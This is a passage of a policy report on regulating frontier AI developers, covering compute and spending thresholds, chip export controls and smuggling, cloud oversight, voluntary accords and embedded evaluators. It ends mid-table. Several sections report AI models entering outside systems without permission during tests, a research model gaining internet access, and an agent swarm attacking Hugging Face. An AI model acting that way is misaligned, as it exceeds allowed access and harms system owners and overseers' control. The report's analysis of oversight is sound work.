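The laws also provide for updates. The EU's Act requires the Commission to keep its criteria in line with the technology, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year from January 2027, taking into account whether developers can tell in advance if the law covers them and whether outsiders can check. The legislature would have to pass an amendment to adopt any of these changes. California's legislators also acknowledged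 in the law that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose avoiding most of these problems through entity-based regulation, in which features of the company trigger the rules. Their sample law covers anyone who spent more than an illustrative $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They argue that legislators would need to adjust this amount less often than a compute threshold because the list of leading companies changes more slowly than the models do.

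Supporters of regulating AI companies rather than individual models compare AI with banking and medicines. Regulators approve medicines one at a time, because a pill rarely becomes more dangerous after it is made. But a bank's mistakes can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the bank itself. AI companies constantly adjust their models and connect them to new tools, and attackers look for new weaknesses, so a model that was safe at release may not stay safe. If the law covers the company, nobody has to decide when an adjusted model becomes a new one. The company could report regularly on everything it is training or running.

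The state laws already go partway by covering companies based on the models they develop and then regulating some of those companies' internal practices. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a mixture like this as a sensible intermediate step. But the safety framework that California requires applies only to a company's frontier models, so a small but capable model such as o1-mini could be exempt even when a covered company builds it.

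Company-based rules also have gaps. A company could split into several to avoid them, but this gap is probably the easiest to close, since courts and bank regulators have long treated companies under common control as one. A real spin-off is harder to address. If a laboratory's best researchers left and raised $3 billion for a new company, the sample law would cover the company at once because it includes planned spending. The revenue test in the state laws would not count the company as large until it had sold enough, and by then it might have had a frontier model for years.

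A company that follows the leaders cheaply could stay below the spending limit too, especially as AI takes over more of its researchers' work. Legislators could lower the limit to $100 million, but that would leave many more companies to supervise. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest separate rules for dangerous developers behind the frontier if there are few enough of them, but doubt that they would stay few for long.

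Stolen or published weights are the most serious gap, because whoever obtains them needs neither a large company nor a large training run. Rules for the original developer can make theft less likely, but they don't bind the thief. The state laws also seem to miss people who adapt published models. The original training compute still counts toward a modified model's total, but California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much compute themselves. Governments could instead regulate the possession of powerful models, but Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that this would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close cooperation between countries.

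### One company under every rule

This example uses an invented company, Larkspur, in 2028 and assumes that all these laws are in effect as written. Larkspur used 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to pretrain a general-purpose model and 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, for a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶. It spends $1.2 billion a year on AI research and development, had $300 million in revenue last year, and sells its model in the EU and all three states. The last column shows what changes if its revenue grows to $2 billion.

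| Rule | With $300 million in revenue | The year after revenue reaches $2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Presumed systemic risk; fine of up to €15 million | Same duties; fine of up to $60 million |
| California | Basic report with each model; incidents within 15 days; no civil penalty | Adds safety framework and risk summaries; up to $1 million per violation |
| New York | Basic report; incidents within 72 hours; no civil penalty | Adds framework, risk summaries, ownership statement and share of costs; up to $1 million, then $3 million |
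| Illinois | Basic report; incidents within 72 hours; no civil penalty | Adds the same duties as New York, plus a yearly audit; up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law | Covered | Covered |

The model is the same in both columns and would be equally dangerous if stolen. Small changes to the company can greatly change how the laws treat it. If a corporation with $600 million in revenue had owned Larkspur from the start, all three states would have treated it as large immediately. If Larkspur had skipped reinforcement learning and let its model reason for longer instead, its training compute would have been 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The EU's presumption and the sample law would still have covered it, but none of the state laws would have.

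## Are chipmakers, cloud providers or laboratories the best point of control?

Once a government has decided which companies to cover, it has to choose whether to restrict who gets chips, make cloud companies check their customers, or regulate the laboratories themselves. Laboratories are the best place for safety rules, because only they know how their models behave and how well the models are protected. But a government has little power over laboratories in other countries, so chips matter more there. The United States can't make a Chinese laboratory follow its testing rules, but it can limit what the laboratory trains by restricting its access to chips. Cloud providers are probably most useful for checking what laboratories report.

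| | Chipmakers and their suppliers | Cloud providers | Laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | One leading maker of lithography machines, one leading chip factory, one dominant designer | Five firms own 71% of AI computing capacity, though not all of them mainly rent it out | Three leaders, two other large American developers, four main Chinese ones |
| Jurisdiction | Netherlands, Taiwan, United States; Huawei in China | Mostly American companies, with data centers in many countries | United States and China |
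| What the firm can observe | Who bought the chips, and perhaps where they are | Who the customer is, how much compute it uses, roughly what for | Plans, test results, safeguards, internal use |
| Can it cut someone off? | Only from new chips | Yes, quickly | Yes, from private models; no, once it has published the weights |
| Precision | Low | Medium | High |
| Ways to evade the rules | Smuggling, renting abroad, buying Chinese chips | Front companies, splitting work among providers, owning a data center | Hiding results, moving abroad |
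| Cost to bystanders | High | Medium, mainly lost privacy and business | Low |

A few firms dominate every stage, so the number of firms doesn't settle the choice. The other rows matter more.

### Why chips are easier to control than data or code

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) makes a detailed case for governing AI through its hardware. A developer needs compute, data, algorithms and skilled people. The paper rates each of these inputs on four properties, and only compute rates highly on all four.

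The first property is that large amounts of compute are detectable. Frontier training takes thousands of chips in a data center that draws a lot of power and gives off a lot of heat, which is hard to hide. Compute is also excludable, meaning that a supplier can keep it from someone. Two companies can't both have the same chip, whereas anyone who gets a data set or an algorithm can copy it. Compute is quantifiable because people can count chips and look up how fast they run. Finally, very few companies make the hardware. ASML's most advanced lithography machines, for example, took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a rival could not quickly replace them. At the time of the paper, Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for designing data center AI chips.

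Sastry and colleagues want governments to monitor the development of AI models as well as their use, because copies of a trained model can run on relatively little hardware. Chip counts might also help states check that others are keeping to a treaty.

Chips have a weakness as a point of control because a sale reveals very little about what the buyer will do. The same processor can train a frontier model or choose videos for a social media feed, so a general restriction on chips would mostly affect people outside the leading laboratories. Sastry and colleagues would exempt small-scale computing to protect privacy and ordinary business. The exemption is sensible, but it would also cover dangerous specialized models that need little compute.

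Refusing to sell a laboratory new chips also works slowly, because its old ones keep running. If the laboratory can't add chips while the world's computing capacity triples every year, its share of the total falls to a third of what it was after one year and a ninth after two. Refusing sales could therefore matter a lot in a long competition, but it would not prevent a dangerous training run soon after sales stopped.

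The paper also discusses stronger measures, such as an international register of chips, limits on how many chips can work together, and hardware that blocks a risky training run unless several parties approve it. Its authors disagree about which of these would be desirable, and some of the technology still needs basic research.

### How American export controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Exporting chips above a certain performance to a restricted destination requires a license, which BIS can refuse or grant with conditions. The rules also cover many chips that foreign companies make with American technology, so they apply to TSMC's factories in Taiwan.

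The rules have changed often. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) set conditions on sales of some advanced chips. These include a limit on volume tied to half of what the exporter ships to American customers. An independent laboratory has to test every shipment, and the buyer has to screen out unauthorized remote users. BIS still considers sales to China case by case for Nvidia's H200, which is one generation behind the company's Blackwell chips.

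For years, a Chinese company that could not import a chip could often rent one in another country. BIS (2026) issued a rule in November to stop this. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a license if it knows the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule covers chips anywhere in the world, including those whose owner changes their use after the original export.

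The threshold for "significant" compute is 12 million units of total processing performance. BIS calculates a chip's score by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800, and around 760 H100s reach the threshold. At 40% of their top speed, that many chips would take about a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and more than 50 years to complete the Grok 4 training run. The rule therefore covers far more than frontier training, and it will also affect Chinese companies that only want to serve finished models to foreign customers.

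The November rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies. It formally removes most of President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have introduced worldwide licensing for chips and controlled the export of some model weights. Morrison Foerster notes that the export category for model weights is also gone. American export policy now relies even more heavily on controlling hardware.

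Data centers that already serve such customers have until February 17, 2027 to get a license or cut off access. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or canceled after the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Some of that loss falls on data center owners and suppliers who had nothing to do with dangerous AI.

Congress may go further. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported on December 4 that congressional leaders had agreed to add three chip bills to the annual defense bill. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

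### Smuggling, and chips that report where they are

CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total through 2025 at 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Indictments and investigative reporting support a figure near the bottom of that range, and the rest allows for undetected smuggling. The median of 660,000 would be about a third of all the AI compute in China and about eight times what Huawei has at Horinger.

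Trade records also provide some evidence of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, but this gap is large and involves the product smugglers would want to move.

Court cases show how the smuggling may work. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro Computer with illegally sending at least $2.5 billion worth of technology to China. *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026) reported that the group allegedly used fake equipment to deceive an American inspector. *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes apparently legitimate companies, relabeled goods and stops in Southeast Asia.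 A CBS News investigation found that Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia, according to *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). Such routes are hard to police because the first sale takes place inside the United States and so isn't an export.

These cases weaken the claim that it is easy to keep people from getting chips. Nvidia knows its direct customers, but it may not know who has the chips two sales later. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would require a way to check where advanced chips are. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft allows for facility inspections, company statements, or signals from the chips.

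Measuring signal delay could show roughly where a chip is. A server in a known place sends a coded message that only one particular chip can answer, and times the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the signal has traveled at most about 2,000 kilometers there and back, so the chip is within about 1,000 kilometers and can't be in mainland China. A smuggler could add a delay to make a chip seem farther away, but not closer.

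The industry disagrees about whether this is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said Nvidia staff had told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Nvidia did not put this in writing or respond to requests for comment, so Foster's account is the only evidence of what its staff said.

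Even a perfect location check couldn't stop an owner from disconnecting a chip from the internet and continuing to use it, though the missing reply would raise suspicion. The check would also show only where a chip is, not who is using it. If a Chinese company rented chips in Malaysia through a front company, the chips would pass, and the cloud provider would have to catch the company.

### What a cloud provider can see

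Governments already make private companies check on their customers. Airlines verify passengers' identities, and banks keep records to help prevent money laundering. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, propose similar duties for companies that provide large amounts of compute, and describe four roles for them:

- **Securing:** They would help protect model weights and other secrets from thieves.
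- **Record-keeping:** They would keep basic records of who used how much compute, which could help investigators after an incident.
- **Verifying:** They would check customers' identities and whether their reports about training are accurate.
- **Enforcing:** They would limit or refuse service to customers who break the rules.

Much of this uses information that providers already collect for billing. A provider can probably use billing data and basic measurements of how the hardware is running to work out whether a customer is training a large model or running a finished one, and how much compute the work has taken. It can't currently tell what data the customer is training on, or whether the customer has run a particular safety test, without looking at the customer's code and data. Heim and colleagues hope that further research will let customers prove such things without revealing their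 secrets.

Providers would also have to share some records. Suppose a company trains a model on 60,000 rented H100s for 60 days, running them at 40% of their top speed. The training run uses about 1.24 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above the American threshold. But if the company trains for 30 days with one provider, then copies the unfinished model to another and continues there, even perfect records would show each provider only 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below the threshold. A regulator that received both sets of records could add them up if it knew that the two customers were the same company.

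A bigger problem is that some laboratories supply their own compute. Of the five large American laboratories, only OpenAI and Anthropic mainly rent theirs, and together they used about 48% of the five's compute at the end of 2025. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to compute that a company provides to itself. That would close the legal gap, but it would leave companies such as Google checking on themselves. Even a separate provider may hesitate to cut off a laboratory that pays it billions of dollars a year.

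The United States has only partly tried this approach. President Biden's 2023 order, which is no longer in force, called for cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without a scheme like this, the American government can't know how Chinese companies use the compute they rent. The November 2026 export rule gives providers a strong reason to find out who their Chinese customers are, though its purpose is to restrict China's access to compute rather than to make AI safer. A full scheme would also need other countries to take part, because developers could otherwise move their work to countries that don't check.

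### What only the laboratory knows

Only the laboratory in the AI supply chain knows what it is trying to build, what its tests have found and which safeguards it has switched on. Anthropic found in its own records that its models had reached real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. A chipmaker would have noticed nothing, and a cloud provider would probably have seen only ordinary activity.

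Laboratories can also respond more precisely. If a model turns out to be good at helping people make biological weapons, its developer can block such requests, limit the model to vetted users or delay its release. Everyone else can keep using AI as before. A chipmaker can't do anything comparable, and a cloud provider could only shut down the whole model. The developer loses this advantage if it publishes the model's weights.

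The obvious drawback of relying on the laboratory is that it may lie. Heim and colleagues point out that governments often depend on what AI companies report about themselves, and companies have growing reasons to hide things. Cloud providers' records could help expose some lies. If the invented company Larkspur told regulators that it had used 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and left out its reinforcement learning, regulators could find the missing 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in its provider's records. But if Larkspur skipped a test for dangerous abilities, or ran the test and hid the result, the provider's records would look the same as if it had been honest. Regulators need their own access to the laboratory to discover this kind of deception.

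So for domestic developers, American states and the EU seem right to have placed legal duties on laboratories, and cloud records can serve as a check. Those duties have much less effect on a foreign developer that doesn't need to sell its models in those markets.

### Do restrictions on chips work against China?

China is the main test of whether a government can use chips to influence laboratories it can't regulate. One piece of evidence is Huawei's data center at Horinger. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimated that about 113,000 Huawei chips were operating there, based on how much heat the cooling units seen in satellite images could remove and on estimates of Huawei's chip sales. Those chips are equivalent to 81,000 H100s, or about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

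The estimate is rough, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye also found two other sites in China that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger. But the national gap is similar. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. If 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents were a third of China's total at the end of 2025, the country had about 2 million, not much more than OpenAI alone was using.

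Export controls are only part of the reason for this gap, since Chinese AI companies also have much less money. But the controls clearly affect Huawei. Many of the processors inside its 2025 chips reportedly came from TSMC, and the chips' fast memory came from South Korea. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of these parts in 2026. If Huawei has only Chinese-made fast memory, its output might stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Controls on chip parts and chipmaking machines may therefore be more effective than controls on finished chips, which are easier to smuggle than the equipment for a new factory.

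DeepSeek shows how far Chinese laboratories have moved to Huawei's chips and how difficult the move has been. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reported that DeepSeek still ran its models mostly on Western hardware and that using Huawei chips had delayed the training of its next model. By September 2026, DeepSeek was planning a data center in Inner Mongolia with at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). Each chip has about half the arithmetic performance of an H100, so the site would have roughly 80,000 H100-equivalents, about the same as Horinger has now. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make about 320,000 of these chips in 2026, so the site alone would take half of that output.

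Supporters of export controls see this scarcity as proof that the controls preserve an American lead. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* warns that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. That is plausible, because an H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, and three million would be more than three times Huawei's expected output for the year.

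Critics think the controls are speeding up the growth of a rival supply chain. Chinese companies have learned to use scarce chips more efficiently, and a domestic chipmaker gains customers when the best foreign product is unavailable. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips have begun to run popular models and are starting to train them. If Chinese developers design their open-weight models for Huawei's chips, companies elsewhere may have more reason to buy those chips. American controls on Nvidia would then affect a smaller part of the world.

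Both sides may be right, but about different periods. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times Huawei's supply of usable fast memory in 2026 and 11 times in 2028, but expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030. So the controls probably preserve a large hardware lead for the rest of the decade. After that, much depends on whether China can make its own advanced lithography machines. It is also hard to know how much of China's effort the controls caused, because SemiAnalysis describes self-sufficiency as a long-term aim of the Chinese government.

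China can apply pressure too. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said one reason for resuming sales of Nvidia chips to China was that China would not otherwise restart shipments of materials that American supply chains need. In October 2026 China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some models, agents and computing clusters. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not giving foreigners access through a website or app. It exempts technology that is already public and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. The controls would give the Chinese government a direct way to influence what Chinese laboratories release, which the United States can't get by withholding chips.

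A lead in hardware also has limited value. Huawei produces a small fraction of the computing power that Nvidia does, yet the best Chinese models are only months behind the best publicly available American ones. Export controls may well have kept that gap from being smaller. But they don't make a Chinese laboratory test its models or protect its weights, and a laboratory that is short of chips may use fewer of them for safety tests.

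## Have governments in fact got more out of a few firms?

If the few-actors argument is right, governments should have obtained things from AI developers that they could not easily get from a large industry. They have obtained several, including early access to unreleased models and a page of safety promises that six companies signed at one meeting. But very little of this is enforceable. Developers' legal duties come mostly from the EU and three American states. The US federal government, which has the most direct power over the leading laboratories, has relied almost entirely on voluntary arrangements.

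| Arrangement | Who takes part | Who checks | If a company breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Seven companies at first, 16 by mid-2024 | Nobody in particular | No set penalty |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 16 companies at first, one of them a leading Chinese developer | Mostly the companies themselves | No set penalty |
| US testing agreements, 2024–2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | A government testing center | No announced penalty |
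| Framework under the June 2026 executive order | Unpublished | The National Security Agency and other agencies | Taking part is voluntary |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia | Company staff, an outside auditor, a board committee | "Morally binding" only |
| Embedded evaluators, autumn 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI | Outside research groups | The evaluators can publish what they find, within limits |

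### Promises from 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden White House, such as testing models before release and protecting unreleased weights. A year later, nine more had joined. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only about half. On protecting weights the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. These scores show that outsiders often couldn't tell whether companies had kept their promises. They don't prove that promises were broken, because a company may have had good security without disclosing it.

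At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Each agreed to set its own limits on acceptable risk and not to develop or release a model that it couldn't keep within them. The signatories included Zhipu, now called Z.ai, so the voluntary promise covered a Chinese developer beyond the reach of American law. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published policies in 2025.

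The same year, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking its pledge by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without promptly publishing full safety information. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments. No official body had the job of deciding who was right. Still, the promises probably had some lasting effect, since California later required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

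### Testing models before release

The US government tests models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. Anthropic and OpenAI made the first agreements in August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to match the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new ones in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

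Developers often provide CAISI with versions of their models that have the safeguards reduced or removed, so evaluators can see what a model could do for someone who got around its protections. Staff from across the government can take part in the evaluations, and the agreements allow testing on classified systems.

A small field has helped most clearly here. CAISI's 40 evaluations since August 2024 come to about two a month. At that rate, it could examine each developer's models nearly five times a year if there were five developers, but about once every two and a half years if there were 60.

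Britain's AI Security Institute has similar arrangements, and in late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. But neither institute can stop a release or require a company to hand over a model. Their agreements also focus on models that are close to release. A check at that stage could easily miss incidents like those of summer 2026, when models reached outside systems during the companies' internal tests.

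### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump rejected a draft order on advanced AI a few hours before he was due to sign it on May 21, 2026. His former AI adviser David Sacks had reportedly raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out that a few last-minute calls were enough to stop the order, even though the draft claimed no mandatory authority. With so few companies involved, a government can call them all in an afternoon, but they can also easily call the government.

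Trump signed a weaker version on June 2. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, according to BGR, and the signed order reduced this to 30. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to create a classified test of models' cyberattack and defense abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, and may work with the government to choose those partners.

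The order states that none of this authorizes mandatory licensing or approval of new models. It also defines covered models by their cyber abilities alone, so a model that is dangerous in other ways, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon, may not be covered.

The White House met its August deadline for the framework but kept the contents secret, so outsiders can't judge whether companies comply with it. The Next Web reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, but according to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), companies that weren't invited to the August meeting didn't know what the framework contained. The outcome of the meeting is also unclear. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies there agreed to the arrangement, but Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) noted that the White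 House had announced no agreements.

*Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026) describes a very different episode from the same month as the order. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on a Tuesday as the most powerful model in the world and took it offline by Friday. The Bureau of Industry and Security had restricted foreign access to the model by privately sending Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company that a particular export needs a license. The apparent causes were worries about a way around the model's safeguards and a phone call from Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon.

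Whether or not the government was right about Claude Fable 5, it needed to send only one letter to one company because it was using a legal power it already had. None of the voluntary arrangements has produced such a quick and drastic result.

### The White House accord of September 29

By September 2026 several companies had disclosed that their models had entered outside systems without permission. The systems OpenAI's models entered included American and Australian government websites. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Trump had called warnings about AI a hoax, but on September 29 he met the industry's leaders and signed an accord with them.

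Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed too, as did the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of the text. Each company promised four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during both training and use, and keep them from hacking other systems.
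2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them as well.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn these steps into law. For now, the accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

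The third layer could be valuable, but each company finds its own auditor, and the published terms don't require companies to release the results. Illinois's audit law is stricter about both independence and publication. California may help clarify who counts as independent. In September its governor signed laws to certify independent AI evaluators and register AI auditors (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

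*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Sacks presented it as companies accepting responsibility for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. It is hard to tell whether the accord has changed what any company does. Anthropic and OpenAI have both let in outside evaluators since the accord, but both had promised to do so more than two weeks before they signed.

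### The bill that one senator stopped

On the same day, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if any senator objects. The bill would have made government review of advanced models mandatory. Ted Cruz, a Republican, objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Earlier in the month, the AI Emergency Button Act from John Kennedy, a Republican, had failed in the same way (The Express Tribune, 2026, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*).

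The Senate never held an ordinary vote, so these failures don't show that most senators oppose binding rules. Such rules had a good deal of support in both parties. The Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on a federal program to assess AI systems, and argued that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough." A draft from Senate negotiators would have gone further by giving companies a legal duty of care and letting the government block unsafe models, but it would also have overridden state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

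Those negotiations had stalled by the day of the accord (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, had already signaled that the House would do nothing about AI before the November elections, and warned against smothering American innovation (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Having fewer AI companies would not have removed any of the obstacles, which were Senate procedure, the calendar and the views of a few powerful politicians.

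### Amodei's plan to slow down

Some of the strongest proposals of 2026 came from a company they would restrict. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities advance without stopping development. Amodei argued that AI had started to speed up the development of its successors, which could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

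His plan has three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators:** Every frontier developer gives outside assessors continuing, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- **Democratic coordination:** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress.
- **Global coordination:** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

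Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and asked governments to require it of other companies. The second step needs government support, partly because competition law limits what rivals may agree on. Amodei argued that a pause would have achieved little in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from such weak models. He thought an extra year or two of safety research could now greatly reduce the risk.

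OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed the same day and promised to match Anthropic's commitment. Such a quick matching promise would be hard to imagine in an industry with hundreds of leading firms. But even in this small group, two of the four leaders, Musk and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis, endorsed the essay without announcing similar commitments, according to Lau and colleagues.

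In a second essay on November 30, Amodei set out what a federal law should contain. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the frontier. Amodei wants states to be free to go further in most areas and opposes exempting companies from liability for harm merely because they followed the rules.

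Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, agrees on both of those points but is much less confident in Anthropic's overall strategy. Anthropic hopes competitors will copy it if it is both careful and successful. He objects that Anthropic also encourages competitors to race, and that even the best current safety practices are woefully inadequate.

### Outside evaluators inside the laboratories

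In October Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff, and compared them to the examiners that American regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions, according to its post *An update on independent evaluators*. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in November with four assessors, each working within a scope agreed with the company: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI explained that the assessors publish independently, but that it can redact confidential information and ask for delays. OpenAI may need a short delay, for instance to fix a security flaw before criminals read about it, but a long delay could make a warning useless.

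Embedded evaluators have a much better chance than CAISI of noticing a badly run internal test, because they can watch the work as it happens. They also make it harder for a company to misrepresent its safety practices. But unlike bank examiners, they don't work for a government that can punish the company. If METR found that Anthropic had broken a promise, it could tell the public, subject to redactions, but would depend on customers, journalists or lawmakers to respond. The companies agreed to this access voluntarily, and no federal law would stop them from ending it.

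The arrangement also depends on having few developers, because qualified evaluators are scarce. METR now works inside two of the three leading laboratories, so it can compare them and perhaps spot a problem they share. If its methods miss some kind of problem, though, that problem may go undetected at both.

### Two pauses and their limits

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. (The September 20 date is from OpenAI's own account, *Managing frontier AI risk*; Lau and colleagues give September 25.) During the pause, it announced that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. When training resumed, the most capable models no longer had live internet access, and a central system could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

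These are real changes, and not releasing the model must have cost OpenAI some revenue. But OpenAI decided when to stop, what to fix and when to continue. *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed earlier warnings from employees about weak oversight of model testing. A company that ignores warnings for months can also pause too late or fail to pause at all.

No particular incident prompted Anthropic's delay. In his second essay, Amodei announced that the company would wait at least six weeks, until January, before it started pretraining its next model. It would use the time to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model does what its developers intend). Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

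Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Two likely reasons are that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and that its competitors keep working.

A simple example shows how much competitors matter. Suppose three laboratories would develop a dangerous capability after 50, 51 and 54 weeks. The world would first face the danger after 50 weeks, when the fastest laboratory succeeds.

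| Who delays by six weeks | When each laboratory gets there | Delay to the first arrival |
|---|---|---|
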